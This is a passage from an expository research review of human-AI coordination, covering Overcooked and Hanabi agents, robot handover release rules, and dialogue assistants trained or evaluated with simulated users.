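People also learned to work around the agents. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving area after picking up a soup, even when a person was in the way. People noticed this and stayed clear. The proxy couldn't learn, so the agent's habits kept causing it problems. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is one reason the gap between the agents was smaller with people than with the proxy. The team's score doesn't measure the effort people made to accommodate the agent.

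McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, trained an ordinary self-play agent for Cramped Room and had people play 20 rounds with it. After exclusions, the study had 23 people who played with the agent and 18 pairs of people who played together. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 soups per round, substantially more than a person and the agent together. Pairs of people improved steadily over the 20 rounds, but the mixed teams' scores stayed flat.

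The people in the mixed teams still changed what they did, gradually taking over more of the deliveries and leaving more of the onions to the agent. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that this had no visible effect because the agent could do most of the work alone. They present the experiment as a demonstration of their software rather than a definitive study, but it shows that the gap Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 still appears with this kind of agent.

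### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations?

Carroll and colleagues raised another explanation for their results. The clones behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with them may have helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations. If so, the clones' resemblance to people might matter much less.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, think much of these agents' trouble comes from situations they didn't encounter in training. When they put agents from the 2019 work in the Cramped Room layout with plates on several counters, the agents often stood in a corner or kept putting down and picking up the same onion. Even the agent trained with human data did this. The agents could carry out every necessary step, but apparently not when the plates were arranged in an unfamiliar way.

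To test the explanation, they trained ten agents separately in self-play. They then trained another ten that started many of their practice games from situations that mismatched pairs had reached. These agents still practised only with themselves, so they had no opportunity to develop shared conventions. The average scores, with an agent's own copy and with the other agents in its group, were:

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: own copy | Ordinary training: other agents | Extra situations: own copy | Extra situations: other agents |
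|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, the extra situations removed nearly all of the gap. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, scores with other agents more than doubled, but gaps of 71 and 44 points remained. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of situations causes most of the failures. That seems too strong for Coordination Ring, where the gap shrank by only 40%.

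Cramped Room shows why testing agents only with one another isn't enough. Separately trained agents were almost interchangeable there, yet McDonald and Gonzalez's human-agent teams still did much worse than two copies of their agent. Some of that difference must come from people being slower, which a test between agents can't measure.

Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did almost exactly that in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent learned by self-play in kitchens randomly generated from about $10^{17}$ possibilities, which excluded the five originals. They then had 80 people play with it, and with several other agents, in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit.

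The agent scored significantly higher than one trained with a varied population of partners, even though the other agent had practised in the test kitchen. It scored lower than an agent trained there with E3T, another self-play method. E3T makes the training partner act partly at random and adds a network that predicts the partner's moves.

People nevertheless liked the agent trained in many kitchens better than E3T. They rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting may have lowered its score, because an agent that goes along with a person's inefficient plan will deliver fewer soups. Going along with the person's plan could well be the better behaviour for an assistant.

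Training agents in many kitchens doesn't remove conventions, however. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained several agents by the same method and compared what they did in identical situations. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some preferred to carry an onion clockwise and others anticlockwise, the same disagreement that had caused the collisions in 2019. When 73 people played with the agents in the same two kitchens, a version that had also practised with varied partners scored significantly higher than the one that had only trained in many kitchens.

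Agents have clearly improved since 2019, but it is hard to say how far the best ones still fall short of a good human partner, because both of these studies compared agents only with one another. The language models in Hayler and colleagues' light-switch game played only with other models, so the results don't reflect anything a person might have done to accommodate them.

### Good scores and bad teammates in Hanabi

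Hanabi scores are easier to compare with human play, but only roughly, because studies used different players and decks. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collected results from earlier work. One self-play agent averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself and 21.1 with separately trained versions of itself, but only 9.2 with people. Agents with hand-written rules scored about 15 with people. An agent trained with Other-Play, a method meant to discourage arbitrary conventions, scored 15.8 in a small test. Pairs of people on hanab.live averaged 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

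The Other-Play agent was already close to a human partner when judged only by score. Siu and colleagues asked 29 people to play three games with it and three with SmartBot, the hand-written program that served as a blueprint for SPARTA, without telling them which agent was which. The scores showed no significant difference between the agents ($p = 0.71$), although a study this small could miss a modest difference. Scores rose in the second set of games, probably because people were learning.

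The ratings were much less even. People preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it easier to understand, thought it understood them better and even judged it the better player. The 19 more experienced players rated the Other-Play agent especially low, while the 10 novices rated the two agents about the same.

Three people scored 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, but all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. Another participant complained about the Other-Play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people said playing with it took little mental effort because they had given up trying to work with it.

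One likely reason is that Other-Play trains agents to play with partners trained in a similar way. Some of its agents still use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard their fifth card, a convention that a person could learn only by watching many games. This can hurt experienced players the most, because much of what they know about Hanabi is how to interpret a sensible partner.

In a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each rated two agents from a set of eight. This time SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings, so the strong preference found in 2021 may have depended on that study's experienced players. Some of the best ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that starts from a literal interpretation of the partner's moves.

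The Other-Play agent had the highest average score of the eight when paired with other kinds of AI, at 16.4 points, compared with 12.5 to 14.8 for the off-belief agents. That didn't make people like it more, and among all the agents except one that moved at random, scores with other kinds of AI had no significant relationship with people's ratings. Even the score a person got with an agent only weakly predicted their rating of it (a correlation of 0.20, or about 4% of the variation).

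Obvious mistakes seemed to matter more. Participants could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. When they marked a card the agent had played, 43% of the time that card was already known not to fit.

Conventions still affect results as well as ratings. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) reanalysed games between people and three older agents. People's plays were about equally risky with all three when judged on literal information alone, but the plays failed 34.4% of the time with an agent that ignored intent when choosing hints and as little as 14.4% of the time with one that considered it.

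## What goes wrong when a robot expects one kind of handover?

When one person hands another a cup, about half a second passes between the receiver's first touch and the giver's final release, according to earlier measurements cited in *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication* (Admoni, Dragan and colleagues, 2014). In that time the two settle where the cup changes hands, who carries the weight and when to let go, usually without speaking. A robot has to settle the same things using a model of what the person will do.

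One model of handovers may not be enough. Strabala, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers*, took people's ease with unexpected handovers as a sign that a common procedure guides all handovers, and set out to codify it. But Lee, Forlizzi and colleagues (2011), in *Predictability or Adaptivity?*, studied trained dogs as well as people and found two handover models, which differ in how predictable and how adaptive the giver is.

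A simple robot giver makes an assumption about the person in each phase:

| Phase | What the robot assumes | What the person may do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The person comes to a set place once the arm has stopped | Reach early, use the other hand, or keep walking |
| Contact | A touch means that a hand is closing round the object | Brush against it, or feel for a better grip |
| Transfer of load | The person lifts or pulls with a certain force | Hold on and wait |
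| Release | That force means the person is ready | Tug by accident, or ask the robot to let go |
| Withdrawal | The exchange is over | Try to give something back |

### Reaching too early

Where a robot looks can affect how soon people reach for an object. In *Meet Me where I'm Gazing*, Moon, Zheng and colleagues (2014) had a robot hand bottles of water to 102 untrained people and analysed 96 of them. The arm took 2.02 seconds to arrive. When the robot kept its head pointed at the floor, people reached for the bottle an average of 2.54 seconds after the arm started moving. When it turned its head towards where the bottle would arrive, they reached at 1.91 seconds, slightly before the arm stopped.

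That makes the handover quicker, but it can cause trouble when the robot releases the object. Moon and colleagues point out that many release controllers are designed for a gripper that is already in place when the person takes hold. Someone who grabs the object sooner may find it stuck and pull hard. Nobody dropped a bottle in this experiment, where the gripper loosened as the person took the weight.

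People also look for meaning in a late release. Admoni and colleagues had a robot hand coloured blocks to 32 people, who sorted them into two boxes. The robot turned its head towards one box as a suggestion. For half of the participants, it held on to the block for an extra second, until its head had turned. These participants noticed the suggestion more often and followed it more often, even when it went against the block's main colour. The researchers delayed the release on purpose, but people may also look for a reason when a robot lets go late because its sensor missed a pull.

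### A pull of three newtons

The most common release rule is a force threshold. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, tested one with 68 people who had never physically interacted with the robot. Each person filled a shelf with the robot, which the researchers had programmed to fail with certain objects. Eight times, after failing, the robot held the object out and asked the person to take it back. The gripper opened when a sensor in the wrist measured a pull of 3 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up 300 grams. If the person didn't pull that hard within 10 seconds of the request, the gripper opened anyway, and its wide base kept the object from falling.

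The researchers saw three ways of taking the object:

- **Pulling promptly.** The person had the object out within 3 seconds of touching it, as the researchers expected from earlier tests with experienced users.
- **Pulling slowly.** The person held the object with little force while working out how the robot lets go, then pulled harder.
- **Holding without pulling.** The person waited, and some told the robot to let go. It couldn't respond to this, so the gripper stayed shut until the 10 seconds had passed.

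Holding and waiting wasn't clumsy, because a firm grip and a "got it" is a good signal between people. The robot's rule just didn't include that signal.

Changing the threshold can't fix this. If $F$ is the force that the person applies and $\theta$ is the threshold, the chance of a wrong decision is

$$P(\text{ready})\,P(F < \theta \mid \text{ready}) + P(\text{not ready})\,P(F \ge \theta \mid \text{not ready}).$$

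A lower threshold helps people who pull slowly, but it also makes an accidental touch more likely to open the gripper. Someone who holds the object without pulling adds to the first term at any threshold above zero.

*Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) reports both errors in tests of two fixed rules. Twelve blindfolded people each took 10 objects under each rule. One rule opened the gripper at any force above 1 newton and succeeded 67.5% of the time. The robot often let go at the first touch, before the person had a grip. The other rule opened the gripper once the person had taken 80% of the object's weight, with a minimum of half a newton, and succeeded 65.0% of the time. Under this rule, a slight upward nudge could release a toothbrush, but a one-kilogram object would have required a lift of nearly 8 newtons, and some people who had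 a good grip on something heavy eventually gave up.

In their own method, the robot tests the person's grip by moving the object slightly up and down and measuring how much the hand resists in each direction. A hand that only touches the object from below resists downward movement, while a closed hand resists both. The robot opens its gripper once it is 99% confident that the person could support half the object's weight and push half a newton either way. This worked in 117 of 120 handovers (97.5%).

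The blindfolds probably made the fixed rules look worse than they would in an ordinary kitchen, because people who can see the gripper can compensate for it. Participants also gave the 1-newton rule a slightly higher usability score than the probing method (67.9 against 63.5), even though the 1-newton rule failed about a third of the time. The researchers treat the two scores as comparable, and one participant complained that the probing took too long.

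The timing of a pull can provide some of the information that its peak force doesn't. In one trial from *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (2026), a robot with touch sensors held on through several brief pulls of 3.8 newtons and let go at a sustained pull with the same peak, a distinction that no single force threshold can make. But in another trial, where the robot was supposed to keep hold, the participant pulled steadily in the taking direction and the robot released the package. It had learned that a sustained pull means "I'm taking this". That convention is better than a threshold, but a person may still not follow it.

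### When the robot stops watching

In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the robot's withdrawal after a handover was the main source of trouble early in the session. Each participant spent about an hour building and painting a wooden birdhouse while a robot carried a basket of materials between their desk and a storage desk. The researchers had trained the robot on 565 handovers in which a hidden person controlled it. The robot used the position of the participant's upper body to predict when to approach, when and where to hold out the basket, and when the exchange was complete. After each prediction, it played a pre-recorded movement.

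Twenty people took part, and 16 had complete records, covering 574 handovers. On average across participants, an observer rated 46% of handovers good, 37% bad and 16% neutral.

Once the robot predicted that an exchange was complete, it stopped monitoring the participant and tucked in its arm. If the participant signalled to it after that, it could not wait or respond. This noticeably happened at least once to 11 of the 20 participants in the preparation stage, mostly because they were attempting a two-way exchange while the robot was carrying out a one-way handover.

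Bad timing later became the most common error, affecting 12 participants during assembly and 15 during painting. The robot mistook gluing or painting movements for a request and moved in too early. It also sometimes chose a bad place for the handover, and could bump into a birdhouse in the middle of the desk. These are counts of participants, so they don't show what share of the handovers each error affected.

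The researchers had checked whether the robot would need to stop while withdrawing. The hidden operator had paused the arm at that point in only 2.3% of the recorded handovers. But the operator had also chosen when to withdraw, and presumably waited until people had finished. A robot that is worse at judging when an exchange has ended will need to stop more often than the operator it learned from.

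The timing predictions had also been over 98% accurate on the recordings. The researchers had balanced those examples between moments when the robot should act and moments when it shouldn't, but someone who paints for several minutes gives the robot far more chances to act wrongly. If it made one prediction per second and 2% were wrong, it would make about one false start per minute.

The hidden operator also adapted to each person. Early in a session, the operator offered the basket in the middle for nearly everyone, then began to vary the location. A model trained on the other parts of the sessions predicted these choices correctly 92% of the time in the first fifth, but only 71% to 77% in the last three fifths. The autonomous robot kept one policy and never offered the basket on the participant's left in 574 handovers. Three people complained about the location, including the only left-handed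 participant.

### Can fast reaction replace prediction?

Instead of committing to a movement, a robot can keep reacting until the last moment. Faris, Tadeja and Forni (2025), in *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers*, built a robot that takes an object from a person who moves it after the robot has started to reach. It doesn't forecast the hand's path or plan a route. The controller calculates forces as if springs and dampers connected three points on the gripper to three matching points on the object. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the gap between a pair of points, each spring pulls with a force of

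$$\mathbf{F} = F_{\max}\tanh\!\left(\frac{k|\mathbf{p}|}{F_{\max}}\right)\frac{\mathbf{p}}{|\mathbf{p}|}.$$

For small gaps this is an ordinary spring of stiffness $k$. For large gaps the force levels off at $F_{\max}$, so a sudden movement of the hand can't make the arm lunge. Each pair has a soft spring for long distances and a stiff but weak one for the last few centimetres. A repelling region in front of the hand steers the gripper around the hand.

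The researchers moved or turned four objects in 160 trials, and the robot failed once, with a spoon. It succeeded in all 20 further trials, in which it started from a random position and the person moved the box just as the gripper was preparing to close. Sixteen people then tried it with a headset that tracked their hand and could show them where the robot planned to grasp. With that display on, 98% of handovers succeeded, in 4.9 seconds on average. Twelve of the 16 preferred the fast controller to a slower one that required them to bring the box to the gripper.

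This is strong evidence that a robot can do without a prediction of *where* the object will be, but it still needs the person to slow down at the end. The gripper begins to close only when the hand is moving slower than 5 centimetres per second, and the researchers told participants to move the box once, stop and wait. Anyone who didn't follow the instructions on their first attempt could repeat it, and the repeat replaced the original. If someone kept the box moving faster than that, perhaps to be helpful, the gripper wouldn't start to close. The trials also ended when the gripper closed, so they didn't test whether people let go at the right time.

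Delay also limits a purely reactive robot. If the camera and arm lag by $\tau$ seconds and the person moves at speed $v$, the robot heads for a point $v\tau$ behind them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, tuned a robot to people's preferences and ended up having it forecast 0.14 seconds ahead. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, that corrects an error of about 20 centimetres. The robot compares the person's path so far with 1,000 recorded handovers between people and blends the givers' movements from the most similar ones.

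Eight people took an object from this robot in 3.2 seconds on average while walking, and in 6.9 seconds when they had to collect it at a fixed place. They also found the walking handover more comfortable. The comparison shows that following a moving person helps, but it can't show that prediction works better than fast reaction, because the fixed-place handover involved neither.

Deciding when to start requires looking further ahead. In *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers*, Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu (2015) had 24 people unload dishes with a robot, sometimes while solving an arithmetic problem for each item. A proactive robot always fetched the next dish immediately, a reactive one waited until the person was idle, and an adaptive one slowed down or paused if the person was taking longer than usual.

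When people had problems to solve, teams with the proactive robot finished fastest, but people liked working with it least. One participant said it was stressful to have the next plate waiting in front of them. Teams with the reactive robot were slowest. Teams with the adaptive robot finished in between, and people rated it about the same as the reactive robot. A quicker sensor wouldn't have eliminated the reactive robot's delay, because if the robot only starts fetching an item once a person is visibly idle, that person has to wait for it.

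### Clumsy movement or a different convention?

Some handovers fail for reasons unrelated to conventions. One test is whether the handover would still have failed if both partners had carried out their intended movements perfectly. If the object slipped or the arm stopped three centimetres short, the handover would otherwise have succeeded, and better hardware or control should help. If the person holds on and waits while the robot waits for a pull, the handover fails even though both moved as they intended. The painting gestures that looked like requests fall somewhere in between. The person wasn't signalling anything, so the robot needed to get better at recognising a request.

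In *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection*, Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues (2026) found both sorts of problem. Their robot hands over tools ready for use. An image generator produces pictures of hands using the tool, software turns these into possible grips, and the robot chooses the one closest to the hand it sees. In tests with 12 people and five objects, 16 of 60 handovers needed no adjustment and 11 needed large adjustments, compared with 6 and 21 for an older method that used a single rule for presenting the object.

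Small slips in the robot's grasp left some objects slightly crooked, which people corrected easily. The robot also presented a mug upside down with its handle within reach, a problem that a more precise arm would not have fixed. One participant took this as a sign that the robot didn't understand drinking.

The camera could see the person's hand at the start of only 37 of the 85 handovers, which included some from extra sessions. So some of the improvement may come from better guesses about how people use tools rather than from observing the hand. Allowing for several grips also did not help with the other phases of the handover. The robot had no explicit release strategy or signal, and 76% of participants were unsure when it would let go.

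A handover method can have a high success rate and still cause this sort of discomfort. In *R2HandoverSim* (2026), 30 people gave the lowest ratings for comfort and safety to the method with the second-highest success rate in simulation.

### Habits change within minutes

If a robot set its threshold to match how a person took the first object, the setting would soon be out of date for many people. Over the eight handovers in the shelf task, 48 of the 68 participants changed how they took objects. Of these, 27 switched between pulling and just holding, 17 switched between pulling promptly and pulling slowly, and four changed only whether they used one hand or two.

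Khanna and colleagues counted changes in both directions, so this doesn't mean everyone learned to pull. The objects and the robot's explanations of its failures also varied, which may account for some of the switching. Moon and colleagues found a clearer learning effect, as people were already reaching earlier on their second handover.

When people adjust to a robot, they can make it look better than it is. Scheidemann and colleagues suggest that this may explain why their participants' preferences differed less than the quality of the handovers did. They also suggest that the effort of adjusting could become more noticeable in long, repetitive work.

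Some designers teach the person the robot's convention. *CANINE* (2026), a system for coaching visually impaired people to use a robot guide dog, also has a version for handovers, in which success includes having a hand in position before the robot arrives. Such training makes sense for someone who can't watch the gripper, but the habit may not carry over to another robot. A person used to the 3-newton robot would have to pull more than twice as hard on the one built by Kim and colleagues, which uses a 7.1-newton threshold for everyone. A robot using the 1-newton rule might drop the object as soon as they touched it.

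## What happens when dialogue assistants are built around simulated users?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a function that splits a text file into words, but doesn't say whether to keep punctuation or very common words such as "the". The chatbot can guess and write the code, or it can ask. Asking is better only if the person is willing to answer, so the chatbot has to predict whether they are, much as a robot has to predict what a person will do when it decides whether to let go of a cup.

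Developers usually train chatbots by rewarding one reply at a time. A complete answer tends to look better than a question, because the benefit of a question only appears later in the conversation. To reward the question fairly, developers need to know what happens next, but having a person continue every conversation would be slow and expensive. Instead, they use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, much as the human proxy played the second cook in *Overcooked*.

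### Scoring a reply by what comes next

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant this way. The assistant writes several possible replies to a message. For each one, the simulator and the assistant continue the conversation for up to two more turns, and they do this three times. The reward for a reply $m$ is the average score of these continuations:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h,\, m)}\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big].$$

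Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $f$ is a simulated continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. The reward $R$ goes up if the result matches the goal and if another language model rates the assistant as engaging, and goes down as the conversation gets longer. The researchers train the assistant to favor replies with higher rewards.

These continuations are rollouts, like the ones SPARTA uses in Hanabi. The simulator replaces the blueprint as the assumed partner policy, which enters through $P(f \mid h, m)$.

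In the text-file example, a model that scored only immediate helpfulness gave a higher score to a reply that wrote the code without asking anything, even though the code removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The new reward strongly favoured a reply that asked first.

Wu and colleagues report that with simulated users, their assistant did 18.5% better on average than the best baseline. That gain is relative, and the absolute gains were small. Compared with the same model prompted to ask questions, the share of working code rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy on maths problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The assistant's interactivity ratings rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 for document writing, but a language model gave those ratings and the training had rewarded something very similar.

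### When is a question worth asking?

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) used simulated replies to teach a model when to ask for clarification. They started with factual questions for which human annotators had collected the possible answers, and created one simulated user for each answer. The assistant asks a clarifying question, each simulated user replies according to the answer it expects, and the assistant then answers each of them. A clarifying question scores well if many of the users get the answer they expected. If answering directly works equally well, the direct answer is preferred.

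With Llama 3 as the model, always asking first raised the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given and expected answers, from 24.8 to 36.5. A version that could choose whether to ask scored 29.1.

Oddly, asking also helped with questions that had only one correct answer, where the score rose from 31.2 to 42.9. The researchers conclude that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. Another likely reason is that the simulated user had seen the correct answer. The researchers threw out any reply that contained the answer, but a reply can strongly hint at it without stating it. People who ask factual questions usually can't give such hints, and the experiments included no live users.

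A simple calculation shows how much depends on the user's willingness to reply. Suppose that a request has two equally likely meanings, so a direct answer is right half the time and is worth 0.5. A question leads to the right answer if the person replies, but costs 0.1 in time and annoyance. If the person replies with probability $r$ and otherwise leaves, asking is worth

$$r - 0.1,$$

so it beats guessing only if $r$ is above 0.6. With a simulated user who always replies, asking is worth 0.9. If half of the real users leave, it is worth 0.4, which is less than a guess. An assistant that has only met the simulated user has no way to learn this.

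### The policy these methods attribute to the user

To make their simulator more realistic, Wu and colleagues prompt it to begin with vague requests, put in little effort and occasionally make mistakes. But they also tell it to avoid small talk and to "provide the necessary information" when the assistant asks for details. The simulator can end the chat once it is satisfied or decides that the assistant can't help. The prompt doesn't mention running out of time, ignoring a question or losing patience with repeated questions.

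The simulator is also given the finished document that the simulated user is supposed to want, but many real people only find out what they want by reading a draft and disliking it.

The assumed user therefore knows the goal, answers every reasonable question, gives details when asked and stays until the job is done. This amounts to a convention. Asking first works well with people who are happy to be interviewed, and drafting first works well with people who would rather correct a draft, but an assistant trained for one can frustrate people who expect the other. (How the two can establish a shared understanding is a separate problem.)

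Simulated users can also behave unlike the people they represent because they draw on knowledge those people lack. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares simulated messages with what real users wrote at the same point in a conversation. Real users pushed back more when the assistant challenged a position they had stated. The main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less and tended to repeat its request instead. It disputed claims mostly when they were wrong, and even corrected the position it was meant to hold. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators behaved more like real users.

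### Simulating the user while the person waits

An assistant can also run simulations during a real conversation. Before replying, it simulates how the person might respond to several possible replies and picks the one predicted to lead to the best conversation.

Planning with a simulated user is slow when a language model has to write every imagined message. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier system that needed 740 seconds of search per turn. Its own method represents a conversation as a point in a numerical space and learns from recorded conversations how that point tends to move after each exchange, so the simulated user becomes a kind of composite of the people in the recordings. The method can then search through possible conversations without writing them out, which makes planning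 about 70 times faster.

*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes a planner with a simpler imagined user. The assistant tracks which item the person probably wants and considers what it could ask. In its rollouts, or simulated conversations, the user answers each question by looking up the relevant attribute of a candidate item. This user never says "I don't mind" or gets the attribute wrong. The researchers tested the planner with a separate language-model simulator rather than with its own imagined user.

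Planning during use has one advantage over training, because the assistant can replan from what the person actually wrote. However, its next prediction still comes from the same model of the user. Similarly, the joint planner in *Overcooked* kept overestimating its partner's speed however often it replanned.

### Simulated customers are usually too easy

In testing, a simulated user can change an assistant's score without changing how the assistant behaves. In τ-bench, a common test, an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop, with a language model playing the customer. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state and the agent produces any other required result.

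Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers instead. Three people did each of the 165 tasks, and the researchers compared the results with those of 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Its success rate was below 63.6% with four models specially trained to imitate users or behave like people. The researchers think this is because those models were bad at following the role-play instructions, and their behaviour wasn't especially realistic either.

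The simulators were generally more polite and forthcoming than people. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people. In one task, a person returning an air purifier answered a request for identification with a name and a postcode and took eight turns to finish, while the simulator wrote full sentences and finished in three.

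To summarise these differences, the researchers created the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives and when, how the user asks for or provides clarification, and how the user reacts to errors. For a behaviour that occurs at rate $M$ in the simulator and $H$ in people, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}.$$

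GPT-4o's score for politeness is therefore $100 \times 2(15.3)/(49.0 + 15.3)$, or about 48. The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with people's ratings.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the simulators, at 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. A higher index doesn't always mean more accurate test results. GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-4o (73.5 against 71.2), but success rates were closer to those with people when GPT-4o simulated the user.

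The success rates need careful interpretation. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that were automatically scored as failures. The researchers also kept only the conversations in which a language model rated the person as having played the role properly. Like the discarded *Overcooked* games, the excluded conversations may have included some of the least predictable partners.

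The 14-point gap is evidence of biased measurement. A company relying on the simulated score could release an agent that works less well than it expects. The gap doesn't show that simulation made anyone's service worse, because the researchers didn't train the agent with these simulators.

Telling the simulator to act more like a person may not fix this. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. It became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, up from 7%, compared with 6% for people. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulated search users, who wrote 37.5 words per message compared with 12.8 for real users. None of the prompts tried in that study made the simulated sessions hard to distinguish from real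 ones, so the researchers changed the model's weights instead.

Simulated customers can make some tasks look harder than they are with people, and others easier. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of the τ-bench shopping tasks with people, using GPT-4o as the agent. They sorted the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in every simulated run, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Chance probably explains part of this pattern, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty precisely and a task with no successes can only improve.

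Across all difficulty levels, the agent's success rate averaged 50% with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2% with people in the United States. These averages are fairly close, but the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator didn't cause this difference in how well the agent served people in the study, but testing only with simulated customers would not have revealed it.

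### When do simulated ratings match people's?

A simulator that makes every agent look 10 points better will still rank the agents correctly. The ranking can be wrong when the error differs between agents. Suppose agent A succeeds 80% of the time with talkative users and 55% with terse ones, while agent B's rates are 75% and 65%. A talkative simulator will rank A higher even if most real users are terse and would be better off with B.

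In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested how well simulated users reproduce human judgements of different assistants. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents, then had simulated users do the same kinds of task. To compare the ratings, they grouped the conversations by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type, which gave 27 groups for each task.

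Agreement, measured by Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. An ordinary simulator reached 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of each user raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. For tutoring, the best profile described how the person interacted, such as how long their messages were and how they asked for help. For documents, it helped to include the person's preferences and writing style as well.

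These simulated conversations cost about 9 or 10 cents each, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 with a person. At that price, a developer can test many versions of an assistant and rerun the tests whenever something changes, which would be impractical with people.

The profiles came from real conversations, which somebody has to collect first. Developers can then reuse the profiles, as Dou and colleagues did to compare 18 assistants. These profiles also contain much more information about a particular person than a general instruction to be less polite, which may be why they helped here when the general instructions in the τ-bench study did not.

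The correlations also describe groups of conversations, not individual ones. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, they rated its interaction quality differently 78.5% of the time. A simulator could therefore predict the average well and still predict poorly how any one person will feel.

A bad simulator can also pass these checks. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten kinds of fault into simulators, such as accepting broken work or stopping too early. Measures adapted from *SimulatorArena* detected six of them, and those adapted from the *Sim2Real* study detected none. Neither set detected a simulator that favoured one agent, even though this changed the agents' rankings. The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had also chosen the faults.

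### Does a better simulator produce a better assistant?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users. One was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after additional training on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

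The researchers then had 283 people write documents with two assistants at a time, for at least five turns. Each turn, people saw both replies and chose the one they preferred:

| Comparison | Preferred the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play simulator vs. original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with human-data simulator vs. original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
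| Trained with human-data simulator vs. trained with role-play simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-play simulator raised the score that language-model judges gave the assistant from 68.5 to 88.5 when it talked to that simulator. The rise was smaller when it talked to the human-data simulator, from 60.9 to 72.9, and there was no detectable improvement when it talked to people. Similarly, an agent can do well in self-play and then do worse with a new partner.

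These results come closest to showing harm to users. The assistant people got was worse than the same kind of training could have produced, though it was not measurably worse than before.

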